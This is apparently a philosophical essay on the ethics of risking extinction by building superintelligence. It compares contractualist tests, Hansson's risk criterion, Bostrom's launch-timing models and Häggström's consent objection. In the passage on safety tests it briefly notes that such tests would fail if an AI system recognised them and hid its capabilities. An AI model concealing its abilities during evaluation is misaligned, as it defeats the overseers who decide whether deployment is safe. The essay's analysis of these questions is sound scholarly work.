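Rüger's most troubling case involves 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain lets you choose whether he fires at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass would let the hostages survive with lasting injuries that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain kills the person in the ordinary box and 9.52 if he injures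 the other 25, so the ex ante test implies that you should let that person die.

The number of hostages determines this result. If there were fewer than 20 people in the heavy boxes, the test would favour saving the person in the ordinary box, even though nobody's injury would be different. Contractualists wanted to avoid this kind of trade, in which enough small benefits to others can outweigh one person's life.

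In the conference talk *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, Ossenkopp (2026) traces the difficulty to the way people's outcomes depend on one another. In his example, everyone in a town will lose a finger to a disease unless they take a vaccine, but the vaccine kills the ten inhabitants who carry a certain gene, and nobody knows who they are. If the town is large enough, vaccination improves everyone's prospects, but there is still a real conflict of interest between the ten and everyone else. This conflict would not arise if the vaccine gave each person a small, independent risk. He proposes a revised ex ante test that takes this dependence between outcomes into account.

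Another proposal, which Steuwer defends in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints by objective risk, meaning the real chance of harm regardless of what people know about it. This would protect the ten carriers, since their deaths are certain even though nobody knows their names. But many everyday risks may have the same structure. Steigleder discusses an example, based on Stephen Perry's work, in which a toxin gives a quarter of the men in a workplace a severe lung disease. If the men who fall ill are those who already have certain bodily traits, no individual faced a 25 per cent risk, because some were certain to fall ill and the others were safe. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist. If he is right, discounting by objective risk would leave the complaints of actual victims at full strength, and the proposal would come close to the ex post test.

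The ex ante test can also favour saving a known victim when too many others would die as a result. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die in a mineshaft unless his employer pays for an expensive rescue. The same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 future miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since no future miner has as strong a claim. With 1,000 future miners, rescuing Jones would mean 20 more deaths among them on average, and Frick admits that his theory then "goes too far". He suggests also giving some weight to the total loss of life. Rüger replies that supporters of the ex post test could do the same, and choose Vaccine 2 on the grounds that a million paralysed legs are too great a total loss. If both sides may give weight to total loss, the vaccine cases no longer favour the ex ante test.

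### The case for judging by the harm suffered

The main argument for the ex post test is that somebody will bear the harm, whether or not anyone can name her beforehand. Rüger distinguishes adding up small risks from adding up small pains. If a thousand people each have a headache, nobody suffers a thousand headaches. But if a thousand miners each face a small risk of death, one of them may die, and the smallness of the risk doesn't make her death any less bad for her.

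The main objection is that the test would forbid too much. Endörfer discusses a case in which parts occasionally fall from aeroplanes and injure people who never fly. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm this way. Each of the ten million people who live under flight paths has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them are likely to be injured. On the ex ante test, flights may continue, because each person's small risk matters less than the travel that passengers would lose. But it seems that flights would have to stop on the ex post test, because Jeb's arm matters more than any passenger's journey.

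Endörfer answers that compensation can make the ex post test less restrictive than its critics assume. He also thinks it is hard to justify paying Jeb properly under the ex ante test. Suppose full compensation for an arm is a million dollars. If Jeb can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, a dollar would be enough to compensate him. Paying all ten victims in full would cost ten million dollars, which airlines could easily recover through fares. For a routine risk like this, it therefore seems reasonable to let the activity continue and require those who benefit to pay the people it injures.

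Endörfer limits the ex post test to foreseeable harms. He sets the threshold at a risk of about 1 in *n* for each of *n* people, but he also describes it as near certainty that somebody will suffer, which is a different standard. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person suffers is only about 63 per cent at his threshold, compared with over 99.99 per cent in the aeroplane case. The difference is unimportant for aeroplanes, but it matters when a disaster would be enormous and is not especially likely.

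### Hansson's criterion

Hansson, who rejected informed consent for large projects, had proposed another standard in 2003. Under it, everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

The word "system" means that people need not justify every act separately. A driver doesn't have to show that today's journey benefits each pedestrian she passes, as long as the rules of the road as a whole benefit them. "Her advantage" means that each person must gain, so a high average is not enough. The system must also be equitable, since a person can gain a little from an arrangement that gives nearly everything to others. In the earlier example of the richer and poorer groups, a payment of 5 units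 would leave each poorer person 1 unit better off and each richer person 5 units better off. Everyone would gain, but the arrangement would not obviously be equitable.

Road traffic can meet the criterion fairly well. Drivers get to use the roads in return for the danger they share, and people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Because drivers put non-drivers at risk without facing a similar risk from them, a fair system would give non-drivers something more, such as low speed limits, safe crossings and compulsory insurance for drivers.

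Nozick's example of the child killed by a car shows that "advantage" must refer to prospects. If it referred to results, no road system that caused even one death would be to everyone's advantage. Hansson therefore faces part of the problem that Frick has with victims nobody can name. His equity condition partly answers this problem, because he can still object if most of the deaths fall on one group or if injured people receive nothing.

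A technology with unequal gains is harder to justify. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for ethically troubling combinations. The head of an AI company belongs to all three groups. An office worker who uses the company's products is exposed and benefits, though she may also lose her job. A farmer with no internet connection may be exposed with no control and no clear benefit. Of the three, the head of the company has both the most control and the most to gain.

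Hansson's criterion would not automatically forbid the technology. A company or government could bring the farmer into the exchange by giving her a share of the gains, for example through cheap medicines or cash payments. But this arrangement would have to be in place, because if she gets something only when the company later chooses to give it, she is not yet part of a system that works to her advantage.

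Whether the exchange is fair also depends on what alternatives the farmer has. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes a contract as an agreement that leaves each person better off in expectation than her best outside option. The farmer might prefer powerful AI to no AI. But if slower development would bring her the same medicines at half the risk, comparing fast development with no AI sets the standard too low.

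### When the possible harm is everyone's death

Few philosophers seem to have applied Scanlon's test to the decision to build advanced AI. Recent work on contractualism and AI is mostly about how AI systems should behave or how people should treat them. *Resource Rational Contractualism* proposes using contractualist agreement to guide AI alignment, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adapts Scanlon's test for systems such as chatbots and social robots. *Against Coercion* (2026) treats alignment as a social contract with the AI.

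Work on existential risk is closer to the question. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers whether we must spend money on reducing such risks. She describes 100 million people who each have a 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease. We can either remove that risk or cure Arthur, who will otherwise almost certainly die. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 of the 100 million will die, so their complaints outweigh Arthur's on the ex post test. But if the risk is shared, either all of them will die or none will. If they all die, each has a complaint, but Curran discounts it by 99.995 per cent because the disaster is so unlikely. Arthur then has the stronger claim on both the ex ante and ex post tests. Curran names unaligned AI as a shared risk.

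AI developers can't simply adopt Curran's conclusion, because she discusses very small changes in risk. If building AI raised everyone's chance of death by 10 percentage points, each person's complaint would be 2,000 times as strong as in her example. Developers would also be creating the danger, whereas she asks whether we must pay to reduce one.

Her reasoning does reveal something odd about the ex post test. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people together has the same expected deaths, 8,000, as a separate one-in-a-million risk for each of them. If the risks are separate, someone will almost certainly die, and under the ex post test that victim has a complaint at full strength. With the shared risk, probably nobody will die, so the complaints almost disappear. The test that seemed to forbid air travel would therefore treat a small chance of extinction more leniently than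 thousands of scattered deaths. This is hard to accept, since humanity can recover from the scattered deaths but not from extinction.

Not everyone discounts this way. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) describes the ex post test as counting the full harm, however unlikely. This test would give everyone a very strong complaint against even a tiny risk of extinction. But it would also bring back Fried's objection, because nearly any act has some chance of killing someone.

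Zameska also argues that contractualists owe justification first to people they know exist. Suppose you must either fire at someone with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. He would destroy the box, although the chance of killing someone is the same. By similar reasoning, a developer would struggle to justify endangering people now alive by pointing to vast benefits for people who may never exist. But those who want AI stopped could not appeal to the loss of future generations either.

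Endörfer would have Jeb compensated after the accident, but any payment for a risk of extinction would have to be made beforehand. But a shared risk is in one respect easier to justify than the cases with hidden victims, because if everyone survives or dies together, no unlucky minority dies so that the others can benefit. So a gamble that really improved everyone's prospects would avoid the main objection to the ex ante test.

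But people's prospects differ greatly. Suppose that successful AI gives ten extra years of life to anyone who gets the new treatments, while failure kills everyone immediately. The following figures are invented, and the comparison is much cruder than Nick Bostrom's model of life expectancy.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Expected change at a 10% risk | Risk at which she stops gaining |
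|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 25-year-old in a rich country | 60 | 70 | +3 | 14% |
| Patient with a fatal illness | 1 | 11 | +8.9 | 91% |
| 45-year-old in a country that gets no treatments | 40 | 40 | −4 | 0% |

On Hansson's criterion, a 10 per cent risk is unacceptable because the 45-year-old bears it and gains nothing. On the ex ante version of Scanlon's test, it may be acceptable, because the patient would lose 8.9 years if the company stopped, while nobody would lose more than 4 years if it continued. This result changes only when the risk reaches about 20 per cent. If the 45-year-old also got the treatments, she could expect to gain 5 years at a 10 per cent risk. All three people would then benefit, so whether the gamble is a fair exchange depends partly on who gets the treatments.

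Whether everyone gains also depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. If the treatments are shared, all three people gain at a 10 per cent risk, but the 25-year-old loses at 15 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes failure rates based on long experience of a component from experts' estimates for a new one, and forecasts about advanced AI are of the second kind. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A developer who claims that everyone gains from the exchange must therefore allow for errors in his estimate.

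Even a fair exchange at today's risk might be worse for most people than waiting. Suppose that ten years of safety research would reduce the risk from 10 to 1 per cent, and that everyone still alive would then get the treatments. The 25-year-old could expect about 6.4 more years than if the company went ahead now, and the 45-year-old about 4.6 more. But the patient would die during the delay and lose her 8.9 years. Contractualists do not add complaints together, so if complaints were measured only by expected years lost, hers would be the strongest. That would favour going ahead now, even if she were the only such patient and billions would be safer if the company waited.

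Curran faces a similar problem with a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of 10 million people. Contractualism seems to require a government to treat one dying man instead of making the city safe, which she admits is hard to accept. She replies that a government with a long programme of such projects can expect to save somebody eventually. That reply does not help with extinction, which can happen only once. A better answer is that counting years leaves out part of the complaint. Endörfer notes the contractualist Rahul Kumar's view that people may also object to a type of conduct apart from its consequences. The 25-year-old could object to a company staking her life to save someone else's, whereas the patient's complaint is that the company failed to rescue her in time.

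## The view that delay also costs lives

When developers wait for better safety research, patients who die in the meantime die partly because of the delay. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this argument to everyone now alive. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work, might cure those diseases and reverse ageing. If it could, each day without it would mean many thousands of preventable deaths.

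Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. A man with severe heart disease may have only months to live without a bypass operation. His chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill him at once, or it might give him many healthy years. He should weigh the danger of surgery against the danger of going without it, and he might wait if a better surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom argues that humanity is also choosing between two dangerous paths, because nobody is safe without superintelligence either.

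His analysis is person-affecting, meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves later generations for future work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He considers only how long people now alive can expect to live, and how well.

### The go/no-go condition

In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises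 life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

On this view, even a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would be acceptable, since a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 140 years on average, which is more than people can expect to live now.

The limit depends mainly on how much life a successful launch would add. If people could expect 60 years after the launch and not 1,400, it would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The general condition is

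*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, making life twice as good raises the 97 per cent limit to 98.6 per cent and the 33 per cent limit to 66.7 per cent. The quality weights must be positive, so the formula leaves out the possibility that people survive the launch but live in misery or servitude.

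Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative estimate, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has shown that any treatment can halt human ageing, so the 33 per cent limit deserves as much attention as the 97 per cent one. In the working paper, he says it is "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the copy he posted for online discussion, he says "plausible" instead, which fits the evidence better.

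### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the expected number of years left to people now alive is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

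*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, while 2.5 per cent of people die. Each further year cuts it by less, and after 9.4 years further delay no longer does more good than harm. On this model, that is the best launch date for people now alive, although the risk is still about 19 per cent.

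Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% yearly discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
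| Adding risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. It delays the launch in the second row because most of the benefit comes in distant years. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want that better life sooner. At a 50 per cent initial risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years when quality of life stays the same, and shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years when quality doubles.

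A better future justifies an earlier launch only up to a point. With a 3 per cent discount rate and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34 per cent, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future.

Risk aversion favors more caution. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends now. Bostrom represents this with a utility function, based on estimates from health economics, in which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x*^0.74. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. The estimates concern lives of ordinary length, so applying them to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation. Someone who thought a few hundred years were nearly as good as a thousand would be more cautious.

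The best delay is longer when safety research moves at a moderate pace than when it is very slow or very fast. In the model that counts only life-years and starts with a 50 per cent risk, the best delay is zero if research reduces the risk by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves too little. It rises to 9.4 years if research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, but is only 1.7 years at 90 per cent, because most of the risk is soon removed.

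The model overstates the harm of waiting because it simplifies the risk of death. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, it assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The actual figure is about 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or 0.8 per cent of the population, because most people die late in life. Using a death rate of 1 per cent in the same formula, which allows for some ageing of the people now alive, extends the best delay in the 50 per cent example from 9.4 to about 17 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 8 per cent.

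### A short pause once the system exists

The basic model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model that divides development into periods. In the first period, developers have not yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists, but its developers have not yet deployed it widely. He expects safety research to speed up greatly then, because researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work.

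In Bostrom's scenarios, this burst of progress begins once AGI exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for one year, then 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. The first 16 months or so remove nearly half of the remaining risk. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then and again in the five-year stage. The best pause is then 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, 1.3 years if it would carry 50 per cent, and 3 years if it would carry 80 per cent. Bostrom's strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. If developers could shorten the wait for AGI, the best plan in the 20 per cent case would be to skip the five years altogether and pause for 1.3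 years once AGI exists.

The rates are assumptions unsupported by measurement. The strategy also requires developers to stop when they reach the harbour. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose its lead. A pause that long would require rivals to agree or governments to act. Anyone who doubts that either will happen has little reason to favour hurrying through the first period.

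Bostrom also considers safety tests whose results determine when to launch. The developers begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.23 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because good results justify an earlier launch. These benefits depend on developers acting on the results, and would disappear if the system recognised the tests and hid what it could do.

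Conditions outside the laboratory can also change the best length for a pause. Waiting becomes more dangerous if weaker AI systems make it easier to build biological weapons or start wars, and much less harmful if doctors find a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than during a 10-year wait now. In the scenario where AGI is already available and the initial risk is 80 per cent, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if mortality falls to the level he expects from superintelligence, and to about 34 years with a lower discount rate.

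Bostrom does not estimate how likely progress in longevity medicine is. This is a serious gap because his comparison with surgery assumes that the patient will soon die without the operation, and a reasonable chance of another treatment would weaken that assumption. In online discussion of the paper, he agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but added that it has been slow so far and that a civilisation that waits may collapse before achieving it.

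### Who gains most from an early launch

No single launch date is best for everyone. A person who is old or ill may not live to see a late launch, while a healthy young person can wait longer. People who are poor or miserable lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

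The table applies his formulas to three people. The figures for the first and last person are new calculations. The last column assumes that success brings 1,400 years and that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success brings 60 years | If success brings 1,400 years | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
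| 10 | 83% | 99.3% | 4 months |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 0% | 95.7% | 12.7 years |

If a successful launch would leave everyone with 60 years to live, a person who now has 10 years left gains at any risk below about 83 per cent (1 − 10/60), while a person who already has 60 years left gains nothing and should accept no risk. If it would leave everyone with 1,400 years, both would rather launch today than never, even at enormous risk, but they disagree about the date. The person with 60 years left would prefer to wait 12.7 years, which would give the other only about a 28 per cent chance of living to see the launch.

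Bostrom uses this conflict to make a prioritarian argument for speed. If benefits to worse-off people matter more, and worse-off people gain most from an early launch, society should launch earlier than a simple sum of life-years would suggest. Bostrom argues that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, and so less time to wait, even though populations in poor countries are younger. Their youth only partly offsets their lower life expectancy, which at birth can be more than 25 years below that of the richest countries.

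The argument also depends on how a person's age affects whether she counts as worse off, and Bostrom considers four answers:

- **Years remaining.** If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get extra weight and the case for speed grows.
- **Years already lived.** If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, the young get extra weight and the case weakens. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50. If there is only one dose, the younger child does not seem to have a stronger claim to it.
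- **Total years.** If people with shorter lives overall are worse off, the two have equal claims. In rich countries, people around 80 have the shortest expected total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most others. This again favours speed there, but high infant mortality makes the result unclear in poor countries.
- **A full cup.** Perhaps it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup cannot hold more water.

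The "full cup" view reverses the result. On this view, most of the extra centuries lose their value, so a successful launch is worth less. The young become the worse-off group because they have not yet had their 70 years, and a failed launch would take the rest. The old have little to lose either way. Bostrom finds that the best launch date is then significantly later.

He rejects this view as well. Old age now often brings illness, pain and loneliness, and he thinks people confuse those conditions with age itself. He sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at 70 if medicine restored youthful health. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people value their lives even when they are ill, but it does not show that the 900th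 year of a life would be worth as much as the 30th.

A prioritarian can also resist the argument without accepting the full cup. Bostrom weights people by how they would fare without superintelligence, but a prioritarian could instead weight them by how they actually end up. The young would then be the worst off if a launch failed, because they would have lived the fewest years. Suppose a 20-year-old would otherwise die at 80 and an 80-year-old at 90, and that a successful launch gives each of them 1,400 more years while a failed one kills them both now. If we add up their years of life, launching now is better than never launching at any risk of failure below 97.5 per cent. If we instead add up the natural logarithms of their total years, as a prioritarian might, the limit falls to 79 per cent, because dying at 20 counts so heavily.

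### Consent and the surgery analogy

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and again does not require everyone's agreement.

Bostrom calculates when a launch would be in people's interests. Someone could accept all his numbers and still hold that nobody may launch without permission. His analogy with surgery, if taken seriously, supports Häggström, because a competent patient may refuse even an operation that would lengthen her life.

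The surgery analogy also leaves out the conflict over dates. If the people in the table above were heart patients, the one with 10 years left could have surgery this year and the one with 60 could wait for a better surgeon. Superintelligence has one launch date for everyone, so launching early enough to help people who cannot wait also imposes the risk on people who would do better to wait. The analogy also leaves out the risk to other people, since a failed bypass can kill only the patient, while a failed launch could kill the patient's children too.

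The comparison with Russian roulette also implies consent, because people who play it usually choose to. Bostrom is right that it leaves out the possible medical benefits, too. A closer comparison might be a surgeon who will operate on a whole town at once, including himself, on a date he chooses.

### What life-years leave out

People also want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, and may want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they can understand. Häggström thinks most people would be baffled if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He doubts they would answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He offers no survey evidence, but Bostrom has no evidence that people would accept the risks in his tables either.

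A defender of those tables could say that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose every kind of paternalism, but he rejects one that offers people very long lives with a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. That figure comes from an extreme case in Bostrom's paper, in which safety research makes no progress. The model that counts only life-years then favours an immediate launch even at that risk, since a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is still an expected 70 years.

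Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he suspects that these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible for the timing of benefits, but it does not cover a grandmother's wish that some of her family survive her, which only a failed launch would defeat completely. Bostrom addressed the wish to live in an understandable world in online discussion, where he answered that AI could help by providing better explanations. He also pointed out that most people already use devices whose workings they do not understand.

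Another objection concerns how the model treats deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of failure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the go/no-go test, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42 years. Hardly anyone would find that acceptable. Yet it seems better in one respect than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have children and carry on human culture.

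Bostrom replied online that the simple model shows only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" on that basis. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the results would be very unequal. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, but they are also reasons not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone. The reply also fits badly with his paper's wording, since its table of limits is titled "Acceptable AI-risk" and its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

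### Future generations and earlier models

Bostrom notes that most earlier models of this choice counted future people. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed the one-off risk of launching AGI against humanity's yearly risk from other dangers while it waits. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of that background risk. Humanity's yearly risk of extinction is presumably much smaller than an individual's yearly risk of death, so waiting is less dangerous for humanity than for each person.

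Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks. He drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely, because if a technique makes a launch somewhat safer, a selfish developer may launch when he would otherwise have waited.

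In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If a rich society gains little from becoming richer, more growth is not worth much risk. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a far greater total risk. Jones and Robert Hall had explained in 2007 that as people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while another year of life remains valuable.

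Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth might improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it raises the danger at first. The world can already build weapons that might destroy it but may not yet be rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth would shorten the time it remains in that position. His argument gives people who care about future generations a possible reason to favor speed, though it depends on a richer world spending the money on safety.

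A small concern for later generations considerably changes the results of Bostrom's basic model. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people now alive do best if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent.

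In online discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications are worth examining because it may form part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current needs than on nuclear waste or climate change. This is a fair description of their priorities, but a person can care more about her neighbours than about people in the distant future and still care whether anyone will be alive then.

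### Who gets the treatments

In the models, everyone who survives the launch gets the longer and better life. Bostrom mentions that the country leading AI development might gain more than others, and that the people who launch the system might win unusual profits and glory, but he places those questions outside the scope of the paper.

The omission matters because the average can rise even when most people lose. Suppose the treatments reach only one survivor in ten, and everyone else keeps the 40 years they already had. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk below about 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would face the risk without gaining any years.

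Who receives the treatments matters most for the prioritarian argument. Poor people gain more than others from an early launch only if they receive the treatments it produces. If they are the nine in ten who go without, launching early exposes the worst-off people to a risk of death for the benefit of those who already have more. Prioritarian weighting would then favour delay, at least until someone had arranged for the treatments to reach the poor.

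### From the model to policy

Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to change the date may have other effects. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. A short pause might turn into a permanent ban, and enforcing it might require a dangerously powerful state.

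The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading company can use up its lead on extra precautions without a new regulator, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government can impose a longer pause, but it may exempt its military or keep the rules too long. A worldwide ban could keep development from moving elsewhere, but it would need strict enforcement and would be harder to reverse. Bostrom sees some hope in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the main computing centres are idle.

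He gives much less space to the possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research, and provides no matching list of ways that hurrying could backfire. For example, developers racing to reach AGI may neglect security, and the investors who funded them may resist a pause at the end.

Häggström regards the limits Bostrom places on his analysis as a "deniability clause". If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later, given that a policymaker might take the numbers literally. Examining one moral view at a time is common in philosophy and isn't dishonest, but readers may never reach the disclaimer. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the widely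 read economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduced the paper with its abstract, which contains the surgery analogy and the advice to move quickly but no statement that the analysis doesn't settle policy.

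## The view that collective authorisation can replace individual consent

Bostrom's model can help identify which launch date would serve people best, but not who may choose it. The directors of the leading company have no obvious right to choose, and nobody can ask 8 billion people one by one. The usual solution is collective authorisation, most obviously through a vote.

### Why a vote can bind the people who lose it

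A citizen who votes against a dam and loses has not consented to it, so if she must accept it anyway, the reason has to be something other than her consent.

One reason to let collective authorisation replace individual consent is that some choices have a single outcome for everybody. If a valley is flooded for a dam, it is flooded for every resident, and without a common procedure, whoever starts digging makes the decision. A vote gives a resident who objects the same say as anyone else, which is more than she would have if the engineers decided. She can also expect to win other votes, and she can campaign to reverse this one.

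Another argument is that a large group can judge much more accurately than its members, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. Suppose that each of 101 voters independently has a 55 per cent chance of judging correctly whether the dam is safe. The majority will then be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 such voters will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 will almost always be wrong.

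These arguments hold only under certain conditions. Condorcet's argument requires voters who know enough to do better than chance and don't all repeat the same mistake. The appeal to equal weight requires that everyone affected has a vote, since people downstream have no weight if only the capital votes. Voters also need a real alternative. A ballot that offers two sizes of dam doesn't authorise building one, and a vote against a dam can't save the valley if a neighbouring country will flood it anyway. Finally, the losers can hope to win later only if voters can revoke the decision.

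A risk of extinction makes that last condition the hardest to meet. The citizen who lost the vote on the dam can still stand for office and try to have the valley drained, but if voters approve a superintelligence and it kills everyone, nobody will be left to reverse the decision.

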